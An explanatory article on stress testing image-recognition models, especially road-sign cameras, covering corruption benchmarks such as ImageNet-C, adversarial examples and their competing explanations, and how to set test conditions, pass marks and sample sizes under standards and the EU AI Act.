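# Stress testing and adversarial robustness of AI models under real-world variability and edge cases

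## Why high test accuracy does not show that a model will cope in use

A stress test deliberately changes an AI model's inputs or working conditions to see whether its performance stays acceptable. It tests robustness, which is how well the model keeps working when the light drops, the lens fogs over, an unusual object appears or somebody tampers with the input. Much of the research concerns models that interpret pictures, and two types matter most here. An image classifier gives a whole picture one label from a fixed list. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds in a scene.

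Both are usually neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers collect labelled pictures rather than writing a rule to separate stop signs from speed limit signs, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

### What a test score measures

Before training, developers set some of the labelled pictures aside. The network never trains on this held-out test set, so a high score on it shows more than memorisation. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on these ordinary, unaltered pictures. For a classifier $f$ and pictures $x$ with true labels $y$ from a distribution $D$, it estimates

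$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(x)=y).$$

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the usual random split makes the training and test pictures two samples from one source. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The test score can estimate accuracy on that source very precisely. For example, a score of 98% on 10,000 pictures has a standard error of only 0.14 percentage points. But the score doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy on pictures from other sources, and the data a model receives in use almost always differs from its training data, which is called a distribution shift.

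A car camera that reads road signs can use a detector to find the signs and a classifier to name them. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) ran existing sign-recognition models on a benchmark's still images and then on its source videos. On the videos, the models lost 20 to 30 percentage points of mean average precision, a detection score that credits a box only if it overlaps the true one well enough and has the right label. Video also includes moments when a sign is tiny, blurred by motion or half hidden. Changes in light can do similar damage. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test on ten types of German sign, built around the difference between night-time and daytime photographs, in which ordinary classifiers reached about 50% accuracy.

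### Three questions about one camera

Suppose a supplier reports 98% clean accuracy for the sign camera. A buyer still has three things to ask.

How does it do on average when conditions are bad in ordinary ways? Rain, motion blur, sensor noise and heavy compression are corruptions, degradations that nobody intended. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, proposed averaging accuracy over a set $C$ of them:

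$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(c(x))=y)\big].$$

The experiments in *From Snow to Rain* (2026) use CURE-TSR, a test set that covers 14 classes of road sign and 12 adverse conditions, with each condition at five levels of severity.

How often does the camera fail in rare situations? An edge case is a rare input or combination of conditions, within or just outside the range the system is meant for: a sign half buried in snow, say, with low sun behind it. If such cases make up a fraction $r$ of all inputs, the overall error rate is

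$$r\,e_{\text{rare}} + (1-r)\,e_{\text{common}},$$

and for small $r$ the first term all but vanishes. Say it is one sign in 5,000. A model that misreads every one of them loses 0.02 points of accuracy, well inside the statistical error above, and a test set of 10,000 pictures would hold about two of them anyway. A car that passes 200 signs a day would meet one roughly every 25 days. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, therefore test rare categories separately in their benchmark of 454 sign types.

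And what is the worst that somebody could do on purpose? An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model gets it wrong, usually while a person still reads it correctly. Testers have to limit the alteration, or the attacker could simply paint over the sign. That limit, $\varepsilon$, is the perturbation budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define robust accuracy as the share of test pictures that the model gets right under every change within the budget:

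$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big).$$

Nobody can try every $\delta$. Published figures give the share that survived the strongest attacks tried, and the true share may be lower.

### Why one answer does not stand in for another

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) brought the worst-case question to prominence and gave adversarial examples their name. The team searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible change for every picture they tried, on every network, and in one set of altered photographs the network labelled every image an ostrich. Separately trained networks also misclassified many of the altered pictures, an effect now known as transfer.

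Their paper also contains one of the clearest demonstrations that average-case and worst-case performance can differ widely. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. Changes computed to fool a particular classifier, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, reduced that classifier's accuracy to 0%.

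Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, followed with a fast one-step method for computing such changes. A simple linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error on images changed this way. Attacks became such a popular subject that "robustness" often meant only robustness to attack, as Hendrycks and Dietterich remarked when they introduced ImageNet-C, their benchmark of everyday corruptions. The networks in the early papers are now obsolete, but the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack persists. Salvatore and colleagues measured 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack on a standard network for small photographs, where the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255.

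A model that rarely fails on random inputs can also have errors very close to inputs it handles correctly. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a directed search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a typical point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The data are synthetic, so we can learn little from these distances about real inputs such as road signs, but random sampling can also miss a tiny set of real errors that lies close to nearly every input.

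High accuracy under adversarial attack also does not show that a model will cope with everyday conditions. Changing each pixel of a daylight photograph of a road sign by a few brightness steps cannot turn it into a photograph of the sign at night, so the score does not test night driving. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded from their experiments that robustness to attacks and robustness to common perturbations are independent. That may be too strong as a general law. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against attacks brought substantial gains on everyday perturbations, although other researchers had already found attacks that defeated it. Either way, a buyer cannot infer one score from the other.

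### The same score from different models

The same training recipe can produce models that behave differently, so even one question about how a design will behave may have no single answer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a recipe underspecified if it could return many models with equally good held-out scores. Their simplest example is an epidemic model. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the length of the infectious period. Many pairs of $\beta$ and $D$ fit those counts equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

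D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices in training such as the starting weights. On the ordinary test set they averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies with nearly the same ordinary test score could therefore score 17% and 22% on the pixelated pictures. Ordinary test scores did not usefully predict which copies would do better on corrupted pictures, since every confidence interval for the correlation with a corruption score included zero. The variation between copies depended on the type of corruption, and the standard deviation was only 0.3 points when the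 brightness was changed.

D'Amour and colleagues found that the ordinary test leaves some of a model's behaviour undetermined, and that this behaviour depends on the random seed used in training. The evidence is the spread in the 50 copies' results, more than the drop in accuracy, because a simple conflict between training data and use should make all the copies fail in much the same way. They saw the same pattern in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, whose results varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

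A stress test result therefore applies only to the particular trained model, and a retrained sign camera needs a new test. Training many copies and keeping the best has mixed results. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares copies trained from different random seeds by how often they earn a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the answer. On handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also tended to do well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. On a set of Mars images, the correlation was weak. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical imaging results to show that variation between seeds also raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model design better than another.

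### Competing explanations of fragility

Researchers agree that models are fragile but disagree about why. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. Of the main explanations below, the first is mostly about changed conditions and the others about attacks.

Shortcut features are cues that work on the i.i.d. test set and fail elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of stars, always at the top right or bottom left, and moons, always in the other two corners. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by position. The training pictures fitted that rule as well as they fitted one based on shape. In a more realistic case, a pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays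 from familiar hospitals and poorly on those from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use the local rate of pneumonia in its predictions. A sign classifier could fail in the same way if nearly all the 120 km/h signs in its training data came from motorway scenes. Shortcuts are a convincing explanation where someone has found the cue, but less convincing as a general theory. A popular version of the theory blames reliance on surface texture over shape, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) points to large-scale evaluations in which several assumptions of this kind did not hold.

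In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples exploit patterns that carry real information. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change within the budget. Useful but non-robust features are faint patterns that an attacker can flip. To show that these exist, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs in ten classes, altered each one imperceptibly until a standard model assigned it to another class, and relabelled it with that class. Although the new labels look wrong to a person, a fresh network trained on these images scored 63.3% on the normal test set when the wrong classes were chosen at random. It scored 43.7% when each class was always swapped for the same other class, so that every visible feature pointed to the wrong answer.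 Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. This is strong evidence that faint patterns carry signal, and it would explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since separately trained networks would pick up the same patterns. It does not show that all adversarial examples arise this way, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite a construction that makes no use of such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

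The third family of explanations starts from the large number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear classifier, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A 32×32 colour picture has 3,072 inputs, so shifting each one this way by one brightness step out of 255 moves the total as much as shifting a single input of average weight by twelve times its full range. Random noise mostly cancels out, which fits the digit experiment. For their spheres, Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any model with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.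 At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, that is about 0.10, while two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.4 apart.

Real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere's geometry is probably not the whole explanation for errors on them. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasize the many directions that lead off the thin surface on which real data lie, though the errors in the sphere experiment were on the surface itself. Salvatore and colleagues measured trained networks and found that the set of inputs a network confidently labels "cat" extends in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of one class. Nearly any picture is therefore close to an input that the network confidently labels "cat". Across 18 networks, lower dimensions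 were associated with higher robust accuracy. This correlation suggests that the problem comes from what networks learn, which training might change, rather than from high-dimensional space itself.

A newer proposal, which borrows from two of these accounts, links adversarial vulnerability to superposition. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and an attacker can change many overlapping features slightly until the effects add up. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition brought more vulnerability, and that training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reports that such training made a toy network drop exactly the 70 features, out of 100, designated non-robust. This is less surprising than it sounds, because those 70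 had an amplitude of 0.2 and the other 30 an amplitude of 6. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more modest claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

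## Choosing the conditions, the pass mark and the number of tests

Someone has to choose the test conditions, the pass mark and the number of trials, and write them into a test plan before seeing any results. The conditions have to be chosen for each network, because knowing why networks are fragile in general isn't enough to predict which conditions will make a particular one fail.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must hold steady, from "robustness to what", the changes it must withstand. The right measure of performance depends on which mistakes do harm. In the paper's examples, a video filter for children should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, while a shop may accept false alerts from a shoplifter detector that catches most thieves. A plan for the sign camera would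 likewise count missed stop signs separately from false detections. As for the changes, Tamponi and colleagues consider a goal like "robust to dissimilar inputs" too vague to test.

### Turning conditions into measurements

The list of test conditions starts from the operating conditions, which are the range of light, weather, sensors, places and users that the system has to handle. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks (ISO, 2025), describes two ways to draw up the list. In the top-down method, the tester breaks the intended use into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions. In the bottom-up method, the tester collects failures from the field and looks for kinds of problem missing from the list. The draft recommends the top-down method at the outset, when there may be no field data, and allows for corrections later.

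Problems in the cable between the camera and the computer are easier to overlook than bad weather. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts image problems by where they arise: the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing, or transfer. A first list for the sign camera might look like this, though the ranges are only illustrative.

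| Where the problem arises | Factor | Unit | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Light on the sign | lux | 1 (dim street) to 100,000 (direct sun) |
| Environment | Fog or smoke | visibility in metres | 1,000 down to 50 |
| Environment | Viewing angle | degrees from head-on | 0 to 60 |
| Sensor and optics | Sensor noise | standard deviation, in brightness steps out of 255 | 0 to 20 |
| Image processing | Compression | JPEG quality setting | 90 down to 20 |
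| Transfer | Lost frames | share of all frames | 0 to 5% |

Physical units matter because the numbered severity levels in benchmarks aren't a common scale. Becker and colleagues compared two programs that both apply something called "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, and the levels didn't match. Even within one benchmark, the steps between levels were uneven. Their remedy is to measure how much each level changes the picture. One of their three measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

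$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the average squared change in a pixel's brightness. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 steps gives about 28 decibels, and doubling the noise lowers that to 22. The measure describes the damage to the picture and doesn't predict how hard a model will find it. Cause matters as well: a detector that copes with artificial Gaussian blur may still fail on blur from a moving car, even if the two look alike.

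NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, provides a real template for such a specification in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of 2 July 2026 to Tesla. The letter is part of an investigation into crashes in poor visibility. Request 8 covers the maximum distance at which the car's sensors detect an object, the maximum distance at which they classify it, and how accurately they measure its relative speed. Tesla must give each figure for four conditions, making twelve combinations in all: clear and well lit, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. Where a condition varies in strength, Tesla must state how strong it was, for instance as visibility range or fog density. If Tesla doesn't have these figures, it must supply comparable test data. If it has no such data either, it must explain how far it expects performance to fall from the clear-air baseline and why.

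A tester could copy this grid almost unchanged. It uses distances, which an engineer can compare with a braking distance, and it separates detection from classification, since a car may detect an object well before it can identify it. But NHTSA was asking for information and set no pass marks. A test plan would also have to name the object, because a lorry is visible from further away than a pedestrian in dark clothes, and define "maximum". The distance at which the system detects 95% of pedestrians is more useful than the furthest distance at which it ever detected one, which will overstate its performance.

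The pass mark for distance can come from the brakes. Suppose a car travels at 100 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and slows by 6 metres per second every second. It needs

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 27.8 \times 1.5 + \frac{27.8^2}{2\times 6} \approx 106 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. A system that detects pedestrians at 50 metres in fog therefore fails at that speed. The same formula gives about 62 km/h as the highest speed at which 50 metres is enough, so a maker could also pass by limiting the car's speed in fog.

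### Which combinations to test

Conditions rarely occur one at a time. ISO's draft requires testing each one separately where possible, and then testing "meaningful combinations", but it leaves the tester to decide which combinations are meaningful.

A full grid tests every combination of factor levels. Five factors at four levels each make $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations, and at 300 pictures per combination the tester needs 307,200 pictures. Software can add fog and noise to that many pictures, but a crew that has to wait for real fog could not realistically take them all.

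Pairwise coverage needs fewer combinations, because each level of one factor only has to appear with each level of every other factor at least once. For five factors at four levels, 16 well-chosen combinations are enough, which takes 4,800 pictures. If the camera fails whenever low sun meets a wet road, one of the 16 will include that pair. If the failure also needs a dirty lens, the test is much less likely to include it, because the 16 combinations contain only 160 of the 640 possible triples. A poor score on one combination also doesn't identify the factor responsible, so the tester has to run further trials.

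Hazard-driven selection works backwards from the harm. For example, testers list the likely reasons a car could run a stop sign (low sun behind the sign, snow on its face, a branch across it) and test those combinations heavily. This focuses testing where failure would be worst, but it misses causes that nobody has thought of. A sensible plan probably uses pairwise coverage as a base and adds tests for specific hazards. Very rare combinations need other methods, including simulation.

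### Four kinds of pass mark

The ISO draft gives no numerical thresholds, but it requires the tester to set the threshold before the assessment, justify it in writing, and judge each part of the operating conditions against its own threshold. If the threshold were set afterwards, a team that had seen a result of 91% in rain could easily persuade itself that 90% was always the target.

The simplest pass mark is an absolute floor, such as requiring the camera to read 95% of stop signs in rain, regardless of how well it reads them in the dry. A floor can come directly from what the system needs to do, as it did with the braking distance. But a floor can be impossible to meet when conditions remove the information the system needs. For example, no camera can read a sign at 106 metres through fog that hides everything beyond 50 metres.

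A permitted drop limits how far a model's score may fall below its clean accuracy. ISO's draft includes this method, which isolates the effect of the condition. Used alone, it can favour the worse model. With a limit of six points, a camera that falls from 98% to 90% in rain fails and one that falls from 85% to 80% passes, although the first reads more signs both with and without rain. Adding a minimum score to the test corrects this.

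A human baseline requires the system to do as well as people. For image recognition, testers can show volunteers the same degraded images, which also reveals any that nobody can recognize. For complete self-driving cars, the usual baseline is human drivers' crash record. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, gives three reasons to treat that record as uncertain. One year's figures only estimate the underlying rate, official counts leave out many injuries and crashes, and the rate changes over time. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

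The remaining option is to let the system fail, provided it detects the failure and warns the driver. Suppose that in dense fog the camera reads 60% of signs correctly, reports that it cannot read 35%, and misreads 5% without a warning. The pass mark should limit that 5%. It should also limit needless warnings in good weather, or a camera that always reported that it could not see would pass. Timing needs a limit too, because a car at 100 km/h travels another 28 metres for every second of delay. In Request 7, NHTSA asks for the time from an obstruction to vision coming into view to the system recognising it, from detection to the driver's alert, and from the alert to disengagement.

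### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

The tester can estimate the overall error rate in use by weighting each condition's error rate by its exposure, which is the condition's share of total use. If condition $i$ has exposure $w_i$ and error rate $e_i$, the estimate is $\sum_i w_i e_i$. The following example uses invented figures for one year of the sign camera's use.

| Condition | Share of use | Error rate | Contribution to average | Share of all errors |
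|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45 points | 44% |
| Rain | 9% | 3% | 0.27 points | 26% |
| Low-sun glare | 1% | 30% | 0.30 points | 29% |
| All | 100% | | 1.02% | |

Low-sun glare is present in 1% of use and causes 29% of the errors, yet average accuracy is still almost 99%. A plan therefore needs a pass mark for each condition as well as for the average.

The average also depends heavily on the weights. For a driver who commutes east at dawn, glare might be 3% of use and clear weather 88%, which would raise the average error to 1.61% with the same camera. A test set with equal numbers of pictures in clear weather, rain and glare would give 11.2%, but no driver meets those conditions equally often. Two suppliers can't compare averages unless they used the same weights.

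Errors also differ in how much harm they do. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a plan can add severity as another weight. Suppose an error in glare is five times as likely to end in a crash, because the sun also dazzles the driver. Glare then accounts for about two thirds of the expected harm. The factor of five is a guess, and such factors are usually the least certain numbers in the plan.

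It is usually better to test rare conditions on more pictures than their share of use would give them, and to weight the results by exposure afterwards. If a tester divides 3,000 pictures in proportion to use, only 30 show glare, and the standard error of the 30% error rate under glare is 8.4 points. With 1,000 pictures for each condition, that falls to 1.4 points, while the standard error of the weighted average rises only from about 0.18 to 0.21 points.

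### How many trials

Suppose a camera reads all 300 test signs correctly in fog. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate were $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest error rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

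Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who runs n independent trials without an error can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. With 300 such trials, that limit is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

The approximation is inaccurate for very small samples, so the interval has to be calculated exactly. Demonstrations of a safety feature sometimes consist of three runs, which can show that a failure is possible but not that it is rare. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and no successes in three with a rate as high as 71%. These are the ends of two-sided 95% intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so the 29% comes from solving $p^3 = 0.025$.

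When a model gets some answers wrong, the usual margin of error for an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ tests is $1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For 88% accuracy on 869 images, the margin is 2.2 points either way. A second model that scored 90% on a different set of 869 images would not be clearly better, because the 2-point difference is smaller than its 2.9-point margin of error.

Running both models on the same images makes the comparison much more precise. Both models get most images right or both get them wrong, and only the images where they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If the second model is right and the first wrong on 26 images, and the reverse happens on 9, the difference is still 2.0 points, but its margin of error shrinks to 1.3, so the second model does look better. A test for a permitted drop in accuracy becomes more precise in the same way if the tester adds fog to the same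 images used to measure clean accuracy.

All these formulas assume independent trials, but video frames are far from independent. Ten frames of one sign, taken within a second, are closer to one trial than to ten. If the 869 images came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a group, they would provide only as much information as about 158 independent images, and the margin would grow from 2.2 points to 5.1. A plan should therefore count signs or journeys rather than frames.

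### The miles needed to show that deaths are rare

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to whole self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. This is the rule of three again, since $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$ is about 275 million.

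The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A fleet would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%. It would need 11 billion to show with 95% confidence that its rate is 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. If the cars were only 5% better, it would need 215 billion. More common events need far less driving, and 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human injury rate. A lower confidence level also reduces the mileage needed. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components, which would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million.

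They calculated that 100 cars, a larger fleet than any they knew of, would need 12.5 years of non-stop driving to cover the 275 million miles. Fleets have since grown, and at the same average speed 5,000 cars would need three months, though the 11 billion miles would still take them about ten years. Retraining is a harder problem, because each retrained model needs a new test. A developer who retrains every few months can't simply add up the miles driven by all the versions.

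A good objection to the calculation is that it treats the car as a complete unknown. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that nobody builds a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence in advance, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the car matches the human death rate, and the only other possibility is that its rate is ten times as high. About 24 million miles without a death would raise their confidence to 99%. If the other possibility is a rate only twice as high, they would need 220 million miles, nearly as many as in the original calculation. Prior confidence therefore saves much driving only if there is already evidence ruling out moderately worse cars, and that evidence has to come from tests other than driving.

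### Testing many conditions at once

If a tester reports a separate 95% bound on the error rate for each of 20 conditions, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one bound is false can reach $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a false bound equally among the 20 conditions. Each bound then needs 99.75% confidence, and showing an error rate below 1% in any one condition takes 597 trials without a failure instead of 299.

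If a model must pass in every condition to be released, the tests need no correction for the number of conditions. A bad model can be released only if it passes in the condition where it is bad, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The danger is that good models fail. For example, a model whose true error rate is 0.1% in all 20 conditions, a tenth of the 1% pass mark, could still fail in one condition by chance and be rejected.

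| Failures allowed per condition | Pictures needed per condition | Chance of passing one condition | Chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 18% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 59% |
| 4 | 913 | 99.8% | 95% |

Every row gives the same protection against a bad model. But with 299 pictures and no failures allowed, this excellent model almost never passes, and its developers will be tempted to repeat the test until it does, which removes that protection. Tripling the number of pictures and allowing four failures solves the problem. The plan has to fix the number of pictures and the number of failures allowed in advance. It should also fix how the test is divided into conditions, because a tester can hide a model's failure in glare by combining glare and clear weather into one condition. ISO's draft requires testers to justify any such division so that it doesn't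 skew the evaluation.

### What rules and standards ask for

Testers make most of these choices themselves, even where the law demands robustness. The main provision in the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and where appropriate their makers must take measures against adversarial examples. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the maker measured it. The article sets no threshold or test method, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

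Article 15 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include certain uses in education, employment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The amendment was made partly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 doesn't bind car makers directly, because cars have their own approval rules, but the European Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles.

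The standards meant to supply the missing detail so far contain mostly procedure. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards institute, lists a European standard on robustness as a project begun on 4 August 2026. In the international 24029 series, an overview of methods appeared in 2021, followed by guidance on mathematical proofs of robustness (ISO, 2023). The third part, which contains the rules on thresholds and combinations described above, was still a draft in mid-2026, and ISO listed the vote on it as closed.

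For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. Makers who follow it find the conditions that trigger such behaviour and reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, against acceptance criteria that they set and justify themselves. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties that a maker can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains.

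A maker could satisfy much of this on paper with a weak test. The *Article 15* checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, has yes-or-no items on whether the provider has documented error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness test reports. Three runs in light fog would be enough to produce such a report. Tamponi and colleagues worry about this kind of arbitrariness and propose adding sector-specific standards beneath the general ones, with a shared repository where providers could add new test methods and lessons. A standard for sign cameras could then specify which kinds of fog to test and how many signs to show, though how far away the camera must read them would still depend on the car's speed and brakes.

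## Testing images with graded changes in light, noise, blur and weather

Testers often imitate bad conditions with software. They degrade labelled pictures in graded steps and record how far accuracy falls at each step. Only real photographs can show whether the results hold in real fog or darkness, but this kind of corruption test needs few resources, and the tester knows exactly what changed.

### The design of ImageNet-C

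Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, grouped into four families, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. These photographs are held out from training, and each belongs to one of 1,000 classes.

| Family | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur | Poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
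| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, local stretching, enlargement of a small picture, file compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions, and the full set has 3.75 million pictures. Some versions at the lowest level are hard to tell from the original, and some at the highest are barely recognizable. Where possible, the software also varies the damage at random within a level, for example by generating a different fog cloud for each picture.

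Networks are not supposed to be trained on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how they cope with damage they have not practised on. A network trained on the test's own fog might learn to handle only that fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types. In an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), they ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. In the final version, they discourage it and ask researchers to state whether they did it. Developers who need damaged pictures while they tune a network can use four extra corruptions that don't count towards the score: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens, and changes in colour saturation.

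### How software imitates bad conditions

In the formulas below, $x$ is a pixel's original brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and $y$ is its new brightness. Results outside that range become pure black or pure white.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every colour value:

$$y = x + \sigma z,$$

where $z$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a larger $\sigma$ means a higher severity. The signal-to-noise ratios that Becker and colleagues measured for noise of the ImageNet-C type correspond to a typical change of about 19 brightness steps out of 255 at level 1 and 75 at level 5.

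Shot noise exists because light arrives as separate photons, so even a perfect sensor counts a slightly different number each time. To imitate it for a pixel of brightness $x$, the software draws a photon count $N$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $cx$ and sets the new brightness to $y = N/c$. If $c$ is 25, a bright pixel of 0.64 receives 16 photons on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so the noise is a quarter of the signal. A dark pixel of 0.04 receives one photon on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so the noise is as large as the signal. This is why photographs taken at night look grainy. Lowering $c$ makes the corruption more severe.

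Software can change an image's brightness by adding a constant to every pixel or multiplying every pixel by a factor. Brightening destroys detail wherever pixels reach pure white. Darkening by multiplication does less harm than it seems to, because a picture at a tenth of its original brightness still has about 26 of its 256 brightness levels and keeps most of its outlines. But multiplication doesn't add the noise found in a real low-light photo. A camera in a tenth of the light collects a tenth of the photons, so its shot noise is about three times as large relative to the signal.

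ImageNet-C simulates fog by blending a cloudy texture into the photograph, which lowers the contrast. It generates the texture with the diamond-square algorithm, which starts with random values at the corners of a square. The algorithm sets the centre to the average of the corners plus a random amount, does the same for the middle of each side, and then repeats the process on smaller and smaller squares with smaller random amounts. The simulated fog ignores distance, so it covers near and distant objects equally, whereas real fog hides distant objects more. In real fog, the share of contrast that survives over a distance $d$ is $e^{-\beta d}$. When visibility is 100 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.03, so a sign keeps 55% of its contrast at 20 metres and 9% at 80 metres.

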